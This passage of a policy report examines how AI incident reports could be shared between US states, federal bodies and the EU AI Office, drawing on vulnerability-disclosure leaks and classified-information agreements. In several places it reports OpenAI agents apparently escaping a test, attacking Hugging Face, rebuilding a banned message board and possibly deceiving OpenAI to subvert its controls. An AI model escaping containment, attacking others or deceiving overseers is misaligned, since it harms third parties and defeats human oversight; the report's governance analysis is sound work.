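- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
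- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

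Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so the most urgent warnings could go to a local agency that the AI Office has never dealt with.

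The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not cover the root cause or the safeguards that failed, which are the riskiest items in the EU's final report. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

California also receives more sensitive information from developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could describe unreleased models, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

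The Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable in California. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it caused no deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale, which leaves only the category for deception. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and it would be even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI described how its agents had rebuilt a banned message board. That account strengthens the argument that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, but it doesn't settle the other points. The paper's broader objection is that a developer has to answer such questions before it reports, when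 the report is supposed to help answer them.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services may choose whether to review their reports. Ignoring them could be a mistake, since people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in an analysis of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues.

### Where California may send a report

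The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records law. It also allowed the Office of Emergency Services and the state's Attorney General to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The law does not mention foreign regulators or say that this list is complete, but a cautious official would probably treat it as complete and refuse to send a report to the EU's regulator without clearer authority. Even when sharing reports with the listed recipients, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

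The list covers incident reports and whistleblower reports, but not the summaries about internal use. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing this material, because it is among the most likely sources of information about national security threats, which the federal government is better equipped to handle. They also want the United States and its close allies to share selected information about AI security incidents. Their main example is information the AI Office could give the US government, rather than the reverse.

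California could send an incident report to the federal government, which could then decide whether to pass it to the EU's AI regulator. SB 53 sets no explicit conditions on that second transfer. But the federal government would then also hold the report, and California's exemption from disclosure applies only under the state's public records law. The federal copy would need protection under the Freedom of Information Act.

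A company can avoid these problems by reporting directly to the AI Office, which SB 53 does not prevent. An employee who did the same would be in a weaker position, because the law's whistleblower protections do not mention foreign regulators. They cover staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without names or sensitive details. If California publishes it, the AI Office could read it without anyone's permission.

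Even if European officials build a relationship with California, the reports may later go elsewhere. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require any reports to be sent to California. The law has no such option for EU rules.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the final text, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The office may pass them, along with the summaries about internal use, to "other governmental entities". The law does not define that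 term, and it neither names nor excludes foreign regulators.

New York will therefore probably have a better legal basis than California for sending a report to the AI Office. The report would stay exempt from New York's disclosure law after the transfer, but the Commission would have to apply the EU's own rules on access instead.

On 7 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law modelled on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each report goes to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General. The Act's list of further recipients matches California's.

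The table compares these laws with a federal bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

| Law or bill | Duty to report | Recipient | Secrecy rule | Power to share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from state records law | None stated |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from state records law, including after a transfer | Possible, because "other governmental entities" is undefined |
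| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | 72 hours | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Exempt from state records law | None stated |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | Exempt from federal and state disclosure laws | None stated |

All three state laws also set a 24-hour deadline when people are in imminent danger. The bill leaves it to the Secretary of Commerce to set a shorter deadline for imminent or ongoing risks.

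The bill reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack became public. A foreign partner could learn much more from reports under the bill than from those under SB 53. Besides incidents, developers would have to report dangerous capabilities and near misses that only luck had kept from becoming serious. Their reports would include any known vulnerability, method of attack or failed safeguard, so a leak would also do more damage.

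The Secretary could share the reports with other American agencies, including intelligence services, and would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of them. The bill does not give the Secretary power to share them with allies. It would also stop federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty, though they could still act on a report to prevent harm. These limits would not bind the Commission. A company could reasonably complain that the US government, by passing its report to the Commission, had exposed it to a fine that no American authority could have imposed on the basis of that report. A written promise from the AI Office to treat such reports only as leads would partly answer that complaint.

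Two more bills followed in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House, would count the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill sets a 72-hour deadline, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The bill would also require a confidential reporting channel within 180 days of becoming law, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. State attorneys general could opt in to receive some of the reports, so the number of offices holding them could grow quickly even without foreign recipients.

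The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If it passed alongside one of the other bills, a different department could hold the incident reports while Homeland Security had the power to shut a model down, and a foreign regulator might need contacts in both.

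None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. In August, one House member was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new rules on containing models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

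### An incident that counts in one place only

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a new model and nobody is hurt. A developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to tell the AI Office. It would not have to tell California, because SB 53 counts the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so none of the three states would have a report to pass on. A developer that had not signed might not tell the AI Office either, and authorities in both the EU and the US might learn of the theft from the press. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to tell the US government within 72 hours, and the US government could then pass the report to the AI Office.

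When a model deceives its developer but harms nobody, it would be useful today for California to pass the incident report to the EU's AI regulator, but the state has no clear power to do so.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that inconsistent definitions cause problems because they determine what companies must do, whereas several ways of classifying the same incident can coexist. A relayed report should therefore describe the event in plain terms and identify the legal definition it met. The AI Office should also not treat the lack of a report from California as evidence that nothing happened.

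### China and other countries

China's reporting duties are older than California's. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company that detects illegal content or misuse of its model to promptly stop generating the content, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Separate rules on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, require companies to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records, and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments.

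China's reporting duties are triggered by a model's outputs or by misuse, so many of the resulting reports may contain little information about dangerous capabilities. It is uncertain whether the Chinese authorities could share these reports abroad. The AI Office has already sent requests for information to several Chinese companies, which is probably more promising than asking their government.

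It is also unclear what official incident channels in Britain, South Korea and Japan receive, and whether they could pass it to the AI Office. The British institute's best evidence may come from its own tests rather than company reports.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, surveyed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They also found clear gaps in cross-border exchange of risk information and in joint exercises. The survey used only public information up to the end of August, so it would have missed any confidential channel between governments. However, companies and researchers cannot report to a channel they do not know about, so a secret one would help only the officials at either end.

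### Two designs for a national clearing house

A foreign official seeking information from the United States might have to approach several state agencies and at least one federal department. A national clearing house would give that official a single contact.

One design, proposed in 2024, is modeled on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Companies and independent researchers would report dual-use capabilities, which could cause serious harm but might also help defenders. A coordinator in the US government would sort the reports and pass the important ones to groups of agencies able to respond. For example, if a company found before release that its model could break into industrial control systems, the agencies could work with the company to find and repair weak systems before criminals had a similar model.

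The design depends on a clear definition of what to report. If the definition is vague, companies may report too much to protect themselves from liability and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little because they doubt that the law protects them. The proposal does not specify how the coordinator should share reports with other countries. The simplest approach would be to treat a foreign body like any other defender and send it only what it can act on. In the EU, ENISA would often suit that role better than the AI Office, because a defender's job is to get systems repaired rather than to supervise the model's developer.

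Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty for developers, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three phases:

1. Before releasing an advanced system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in this argument counts as an incident.
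2. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the system, and can require all relevant developers to improve their security.

Under the proposal, if a developer claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit a software flaw, and a user then does exactly that with the model's help, the developer must report it even if the user caused no damage. The rule therefore covers near misses, which most existing laws leave out. But it applies only to systems released to the public. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases making such claims for internal use too, and without that extension the rule would miss an attack by an unreleased model.

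Ortega's definition would also make reports harder to relay. Because each incident depends on a claim in a developer's national security case, the AI Office might need part of that document to understand why the event mattered. The document could show an attacker which assumptions the developer's safety depends on. A sender could avoid this by quoting only the claim that failed and describing the new evidence. The third phase might be more useful to Europe than the reports themselves, because if the agency made every developer fix a weakness, European users of the same models would benefit without the AI Office ever seeing the report.

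### Sharing among companies

The agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to get into or manipulate models, and technical signs that an attack is under way. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons or advanced hacking. Much of this information would never appear in an SB 53 report, because nobody has been hurt yet.

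The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting and warns against mixing it with voluntary sharing. The warning serves its members' interests, but it is sensible. An engineer can warn a competitor about a new jailbreak within hours, but if the message might be used as evidence by the EU regulator, lawyers at the engineer's company would want to check it first, leaving the competitor exposed in the meantime.

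The AI Office would therefore do better to require companies to report to it directly than to use the Forum's channel. A company that learns through the Forum of a serious incident involving its own model still has to report it under Article 55, and the AI Office can ask when the company first knew. For dangers that have not yet caused an incident, the Forum could send the AI Office short warnings that omit the technical details and the name of the member that found the problem.

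## Confidential reports that leaked or were misused

Governments and security companies have long received confidential reports about unpatched software flaws, troubled banks and the defences of chemical plants, and some have reached spies or thieves. No comparable theft of an AI incident report appears to be publicly known. The older cases are therefore the best guide to the danger, although the evidence for some is much weaker than for others.

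### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 three Chinese authorities issued rules on software flaws, which took effect that September. Cary and Del Rosso explain the rules in *Sleight of hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank. Companies doing business in China must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about flaws in their own products and in products they use within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw, and they may describe a flaw before a patch exists only if they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. The government therefore usually learns of a flaw while attackers can still use it.

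The ministry seems to take the duty seriously. According to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), it suspended a partnership with the technology company Alibaba for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not promptly reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. It is unclear which legal power the ministry used.

The rules require the ministry to pass what it receives to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's national cybersecurity response team. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and gives partner organisations access so that they can build the information into security products. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Another is a military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. An intelligence officer could therefore read a company's report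 after two transfers, both lawful in China.

The rules and the partner lists are good evidence that this route exists, but they don't show that any particular flaw was passed along it and then used in an attack. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days (flaws with no patch yet) and called this a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that the early fears "have likely been realised", but it relied on the same Microsoft report.

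The evidence of misuse is stronger for an older, voluntary database that the Ministry of State Security runs itself. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the ministry had probably held back serious flaws while its hackers used them. The database's monthly archive now stops in the month that research appeared, because the ministry deleted its historical data. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

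Cary and Del Rosso estimate that 151 companies report at least 1,955 flaws a year to this older database, 141 of them critical. They calculated these figures from the minimum each company must submit to remain a member, not from actual submissions.

Defenders seem to have gained little from the 2021 rule. CNCERT/CC's database for industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws, the manufacturers would have issued patches and the database would have published the entries. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso anonymously that it had reported flaws in its own products and received no reports about its products in return. This is only one account, but it fits the figures. The system may still help Chinese security companies detect attacks if they can see all the reports,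 but Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that they can.

The AI Office is in a different position because the Commission has no hacking service and no EU rule automatically sends AI incident reports to an intelligence agency. But Article 78 of the AI Act does not expressly ban using a reported flaw to mount an attack, and member states keep their powers over national security. In China, the intelligence service was two steps away from the ministry that collected reports, which suggests that a foreign government should ask who else receives reports from the bodies the AI Office shares them with.

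The Chinese rule could also affect European warnings. Suppose the AI Office learned that a model had exploited a flaw in office software, and an EU agency warned the companies that use it. Any of those companies that also did business in China might have to report the flaw to the Chinese ministry within 48 hours. This is an inference from the rule's wording, but the possibility is a reason to keep technical details out of a broad warning until a patch is available.

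### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products before it releases a patch, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. After hackers attacked its document-sharing software, SharePoint, in the summer of 2025, Microsoft investigated whether one of these companies had leaked details of the flaws.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
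|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates the flaw at a hacking contest |
| 24 June and 3 July | Microsoft notifies members of the programme |
| 7 July | Microsoft notifies members again, and the first known attacks begin |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch that only partly fixes the problem |
| 18 July | The attacks reach the US Department of Energy |
| 20 July | Microsoft issues an emergency update |

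The notification dates come from a Trend Micro executive quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The attackers broke into American federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). Cyber Security News reports that the company that first detected the attacks counted more than 400 compromised systems. Microsoft attributed attacks to groups based in China, one of which used the flaws to install ransomware.

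A leak from the programme is suspected but not established. The timing is suggestive because the first attacks came a day before the patch, so the attackers could not have found the flaw by studying the patch. But they could have found it independently or learned of it from someone connected with the contest. Even if there was a leak, it might not explain most of the damage, because after 8 July anyone could examine the incomplete patch for what it had missed. Microsoft does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

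An earlier leak is better documented. In 2012 Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech for breaking its confidentiality agreement by leaking code that demonstrated a Windows flaw. The agreement gave Microsoft grounds to expel the company, but expelling it could not make the code secret again.

After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft restricted members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to a spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those companies now get a general written description instead of working exploit code, according to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. The rule applies to any member bound by such a law, even without proof that it did anything wrong, so honest Chinese security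 companies may protect their customers more slowly.

Of all the cases here, Microsoft's most resembles the exchange of test results among AI safety institutes. The sender chose its partners, they had a good defensive reason to receive the information, and they had promised to keep it secret. An institute could also adopt Microsoft's remedy fairly easily, by telling the AI Office that a certain type of prompt defeats a model's safeguards without including the prompts. The AI Office would lose less than Microsoft's partners did, because they needed the details to build a defence, whereas a regulator can often start by questioning the company.

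The investigation also shows how hard it is to trace a leak when many organisations hold the same document. If the British institute sent a finding only to the AI Office and the model's developer, it would have three places to check, including its own offices.

### Thefts from banking, chemical and medicines authorities

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, discovered in February 2025 that an intruder was using an administrator's account to read its staff's email. In April it told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about the financial condition of the institutions it supervises. Bloomberg reported that the intruder had been able to read about 150,000 messages since 2023. The OCC confirmed the break-in but did not publicly say who was responsible. Its acting head blamed long-standing organisational weaknesses.

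JPMorgan Chase and BNY then limited the information they sent the OCC electronically, according to Bloomberg. American banks must let their supervisor examine them, so the two banks could change how they delivered the information but could not refuse to provide it. A foreign government that volunteers reports to the AI Office has no such duty and could stop sending them.

The intruder in the OCC case found the sensitive material in officials' mailboxes and did not need to break into a secure archive. Even if the AI Office stored incident reports on a well-protected server, their most important passages could still leak if staff quoted them in ordinary emails.

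In the second American case, an intruder got into an online system run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in January 2024. Chemical plants used the system to submit information about the dangerous substances they held, their weak points and their security plans. The intruder got in through a remote-access product made by Ivanti, a few days after CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in that product, and had access for about three days.

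CISA found no evidence that anyone copied the plants' data. It said that it had encrypted the files and that the intruder had no access to the keys, but it still warned the plants that someone might have seen their submissions. It also advised users to change any password they had reused elsewhere. The case is some evidence that encryption can limit the damage when other defences fail.

The legal basis for the chemical security programme expired in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it, but the agency still held the plants' files six months later. Article 78 sets no date for deletion, so the AI Office could also keep reports about models long after their makers have withdrawn them. A foreign sender could ask for a fixed date on which the Office must either delete a report or explain why it still needs it.

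The closest precedent inside the EU dates from December 2020, when the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. Pfizer and BioNTech said the hackers had accessed documents from their application for approval of a Covid-19 vaccine. In January 2021 some of the stolen material appeared online. The agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant later blamed Russian and Chinese spies, citing unnamed sources, but the agency did not publicly confirm this.

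Both the agency and the companies confirmed the theft. Like the AI Office, the agency held confidential files from competing companies and had to judge whether their products were safe. The alterations point to another danger, which is that someone who stole an AI incident report could change a few sentences to make a model look much more dangerous, or much safer, before releasing it. The AI Office might then be unable to correct the forgery without publishing confidential parts of the original. It could reduce this problem by agreeing with the sender in advance on a short public statement about each serious report.

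Hackers have also attacked the Commission more recently. In January 2026 it found traces of an intrusion into the system that manages its staff's mobile devices, and said the attackers might have obtained some names and phone numbers. In March it discovered an attack on the cloud infrastructure behind its public websites. It said the attackers appeared to have taken data from the websites but had not reached its internal systems.

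Neither incident is known to have exposed AI Office files, so both are weak evidence about the security of its archive. The first could still matter to a foreign sender, because a criminal who has an official's name and number can more convincingly ask an institute to send a report to the wrong address. The sender should confirm such requests through a contact it already knows.

### The dispute over the Cyber Resilience Act

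The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, often before a patch exists. Critics predicted that hackers and spies would want to steal the resulting archive. In June 2023 a group of organisations warned, in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), that dozens of agencies would hold "real-time databases" of unrepaired flaws. That October, 56 experts signed a second letter, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Some worked for companies that would have to file reports, such as Google and Panasonic, but others came from research and civil-society groups with no such interest.

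The second letter, in R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that governments could use the flaws for surveillance and that most member states had no transparent oversight to prevent this. It said thieves had already stolen information about flaws from some of the best-protected organisations in the world. It argued that even a brief report could be dangerous, because a skilled person who knows that a flaw exists can often reconstruct it. It also warned that researchers might stop telling manufacturers about flaws if each message set off a series of notifications to governments.

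The experts wanted lawmakers to drop the duty or change it in four ways:

- ban agencies from using or sharing reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack
- require reports only after a patch or other remedy was public, within 72 hours
- exclude flaws that only good-faith researchers had exploited
- base the rules on the international standard for disclosing flaws

The duty's narrow scope answers part of this concern. The duty covers only flaws that an attacker is already using, so at least one hostile group knows about each flaw before any agency does, and a leak would mainly help other attackers catch up. That could still be very harmful, as the SharePoint attacks suggest, because a flaw does much more damage when every criminal group knows about it than when only one careful spy does.

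Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and did not let manufacturers delay reporting until a patch was ready. Reports now go to a national response team, which forwards them to the teams in other member states where the product is on sale. ENISA normally sees them at the same time. A report on a product sold throughout the EU could therefore have 28 official recipients, the same number as in the worst case of the leak-probability model.

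The main safeguard is that manufacturers supply the details in stages. For an exploited flaw, the table shows selected fields from the August version of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

| Information | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product affected | Required | Carried over or updated | Carried over or updated |
| General nature of the flaw and of the exploit | Optional | Required | Carried over or updated |
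| What users can do to protect themselves | Optional | Required | Carried over or updated |
| Full description of the flaw | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Who exploited it | Optional | Optional | Required if known |

The final report is due 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available. If a manufacturer learns of an attack on 1 October and releases a patch on 20 October, it must send an early warning by 2 October and a notification by 4 October, but it can withhold the full description until 3 November. By then careful users will have installed the patch. The Code of Practice for AI models offers less protection, because a developer may have to explain the problem in an update before fixing it.

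But for "severe incidents", the Cyber Resilience Act requires a final report one month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not the manufacturer has finished its repairs, and the report must include the likely threat or root cause. Many AI reports would resemble these incident reports more than reports of a single flaw. An AI reporting system modeled on the Act should therefore apply the Act's timetable for flaws to these reports too, so that the full technical explanation is due only after a remedy exists.

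### When a report may wait

The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) also allows the first national team to delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) explains when. The danger of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and restrictions on how recipients handle the report must be insufficient to deal with that danger. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

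- the manufacturer expects to have a remedy within 72 hours
- the report contains enough information to build an exploit
- the other teams can protect their countries with only part of the report
- the flaw is already going through coordinated disclosure, with the national team as intermediary

In the first case, the team must forward the report if the remedy does not arrive in time, and in the second and third, once a remedy is available. Without these limits, a manufacturer could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing flaw.

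A team may also withhold a report from a particular country if hackers have recently compromised that country's team, or if there is good reason to think that team cannot keep the information secret, for example because its software is outdated. The excluded team must then show that it has fixed the problem. This rule directly addresses the risk of sharing reports with a team whose security is weak, but it may be awkward to use because one member state has to tell ENISA why it doesn't trust another. Finally, teams may stop using the platform if hackers compromise it.

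ENISA can receive a reduced version of the 72-hour notification of an exploited flaw only if the manufacturer indicates that attackers have exploited the flaw in just one member state, that sharing would harm that state's essential interests, or that sharing would itself create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit and that someone has raised security grounds. If ENISA sees a danger to the whole EU market, it can recommend, but not order, that the national team release the rest.

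A foreign government could give the AI Office a similar minimum notice, such as the short warning that would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, and state that it was withholding the technical details. However, the Cyber Resilience Act does not allow the reduced version for severe incidents, so the reports most like those about AI again get the weaker protection.

Lawmakers met some of the critics' demands. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used, which excludes good-faith research. For flaws without a remedy, Article 16 requires strict security and limits access to people who need to know. But neither that article nor the Act's general confidentiality rule meets the most important demand, an explicit ban on intelligence services using reported flaws. The Chinese evidence suggests that such a ban would be worth having, although outsiders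 would find it hard to check whether a service obeyed it.

The European Union's *Article 63 Confidentiality* allows the Commission and member states to exchange sensitive information with "relevant authorities" in countries that have suitable confidentiality arrangements, whereas the AI Act allows this only with regulators. The British institute could therefore qualify more easily for information about a flaw in a product than for information about the model that found it.

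### The first three months of reporting

Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, when ENISA opened the reporting platform. The start was rather rushed. Six days earlier, ENISA had not yet published the platform's web address, and its advice for an outage was to wait, according to ComplexDiscovery. Companies must type each report into a web form because the platform cannot yet accept reports directly from their own systems (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). As written, the law applies fines for breaking the rules only from December 2027.

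ENISA says that national teams, manufacturers and others tested the platform's security before the launch, and that it will repeat the tests when necessary. A security company, AISLE (2026), also reviewed the code for ENISA using AI tools and announced the work in a press release. Neither ENISA's statement nor the press release includes the test findings.

Some remaining weaknesses concern who can use the platform. According to the October version of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a manufacturer can have up to 21 representatives, all of whom can read its submitted reports. Users must log in with two forms of identification, but a new representative can file up to 20 reports before a national team must confirm that the person works for the manufacturer. This avoids delays in an emergency, but it could also let an impostor send false reports, which would waste the teams' time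 and might lead them to issue a harmful warning.

No leak from the platform appears to have been made public as of early December 2026. After less than three months, that is weak evidence of safety, because the OCC's intruder went unnoticed for well over a year. ENISA must tell the national teams and the Commission about any security incident affecting the platform, but Article 16 does not require it to tell the public. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028. Until then, outsiders will find it difficult to judge whether the experts' fears are justified or how much good the reporting duty does.

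The Act may also cover some AI incidents, depending on an untested definition. The definition requires reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" exploited a flaw without the system owner's permission. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did, it is unclear whether the agent counts as a malicious actor when nobody intended the attack. A manufacturer could argue that it does not and send no report, even though its customers would be in as much danger as if a person had attacked.

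ENISA plans to let any person or organisation submit voluntary reports through the platform, including reports of near misses. A foreign safety institute could then report a software flaw that a model had found, even if nobody had exploited the flaw. The report would reach people who can get the product repaired, but the institute would still need another way to tell the AI Office what the model can do.

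## How other fields exchange sensitive reports across borders

Intelligence services, police forces, financial supervisors and aviation authorities routinely send sensitive reports abroad. Some of their rules give a foreign sender control over its reports, which the AI Act does not. The EU has already agreed such rules with Britain and the United States.

### Classified information

The EU has four levels of classified information, based on how much harm a leak could do. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) reserves the highest, Top Secret, for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave prejudice" to the essential interests of the EU or a member state. A leak of Secret information could seriously harm those interests, a leak of Confidential information could harm them, and a leak of Restricted information would only be disadvantageous to them.

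A Commission official can read information at these levels only if they need it for a particular task (the need-to-know rule) and have had a security briefing. From Confidential upwards, the official also needs a security authorisation. Their home country first investigates whether they are loyal and reliable, and the Commission can then grant access for up to five years.

These rules protect mainly against careless circulation and insiders who might pass on secrets. They also suit an archive of AI reports, because they account for the fact that a collection of documents may need more protection than any single document in it. After a suspected leak, the Commission must inform the originator and use investigators who were not directly involved.

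The system slows the sharing of reports and can exclude relevant experts. Even the AI Office's best specialist on a model cannot read a Confidential report about it without an authorisation. How well the system works is hard to judge because governments seldom publish their failures.

### What the agreements with Britain and the US could carry

The EU's agreements with the two countries set out which levels correspond:

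| EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Top Secret | Top Secret |
| Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Confidential | No equivalent | Confidential |
| Restricted | Official-Sensitive | No equivalent |

The Council of the EU's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021) applies to the Commission and therefore to the AI Office. The British government could already use it to send the Office an AI report, if the government classifies the report and security officials on both sides agree that the Commission can protect it. The agreement does not oblige either side to share anything.

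Sharing looks most promising at the lowest classification level. Pistillo and Stix think the British institute most likely marks what it receives from developers as Official-Sensitive, with an extra label for commercial material. Official-Sensitive corresponds to EU Restricted, so AI Office staff could read the material without a security authorisation. A slightly more sensitive finding could be marked Secret, the next British level, and most of those staff could then be unable to read it.

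Under the agreement, the Commission needs written consent to pass a report to third parties or use it for any purpose other than the one for which Britain supplied it. This is originator control, which Article 78 of the AI Act does not give foreign governments. A treaty of this kind also takes precedence over ordinary EU legislation, unlike an administrative arrangement under Article 78(5).

Britain could therefore specify that the AI Office may use a report to assess a risk and to question the company, but not as evidence for a fine. It should explicitly mention questioning the company, because otherwise the Office might have to ask permission before acting on the report.

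If a court demands the report, the Commission must take Britain's views into account as far as possible but may still have to hand it over. The special consent rule in the EU's public-access law starts at Confidential, so it excludes Restricted documents, though the agreement's own ban on publication still covers them. The two sides must consult in writing before deciding on any request for access.

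The agreement does not cover ENISA or the outside contractors who run evaluations for the AI Office, so the Office would need written consent to share a report with either. The agreement does not mention national market surveillance authorities, so a sender should state whether they may see the report.

The EU's agreement with the United States (European Union, 2007) is a poorer fit. It lists no US equivalent of the EU's Restricted level, so it does not cover reports that the US government restricts without classifying. Everyone who reads a report sent under the agreement needs a security clearance. California cannot use it because only the federal government can assign US classifications.

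Under the EU-US agreement on exchanging classified information, written American reports go by default to the registry of the Council, where member states' governments meet. The registry then forwards them to all the member states and the Commission, a total of 28 recipients. An American sender can instead name specific officials as the only recipients, but the agreement treats this as an exception for operational reasons. Statewatch's *EU-USA agreement on the exchange of classified information* criticises the agreement because neither the European Parliament nor national parliaments had a say in it.

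The two sides could solve some of these problems with a supplement for AI. Article 19 allows further agreements, and a Council of the EU text on launches of Galileo, the EU's navigation satellites, already builds on it. An AI supplement could cover American material below Confidential and allow reports to go directly to named AI Office staff.

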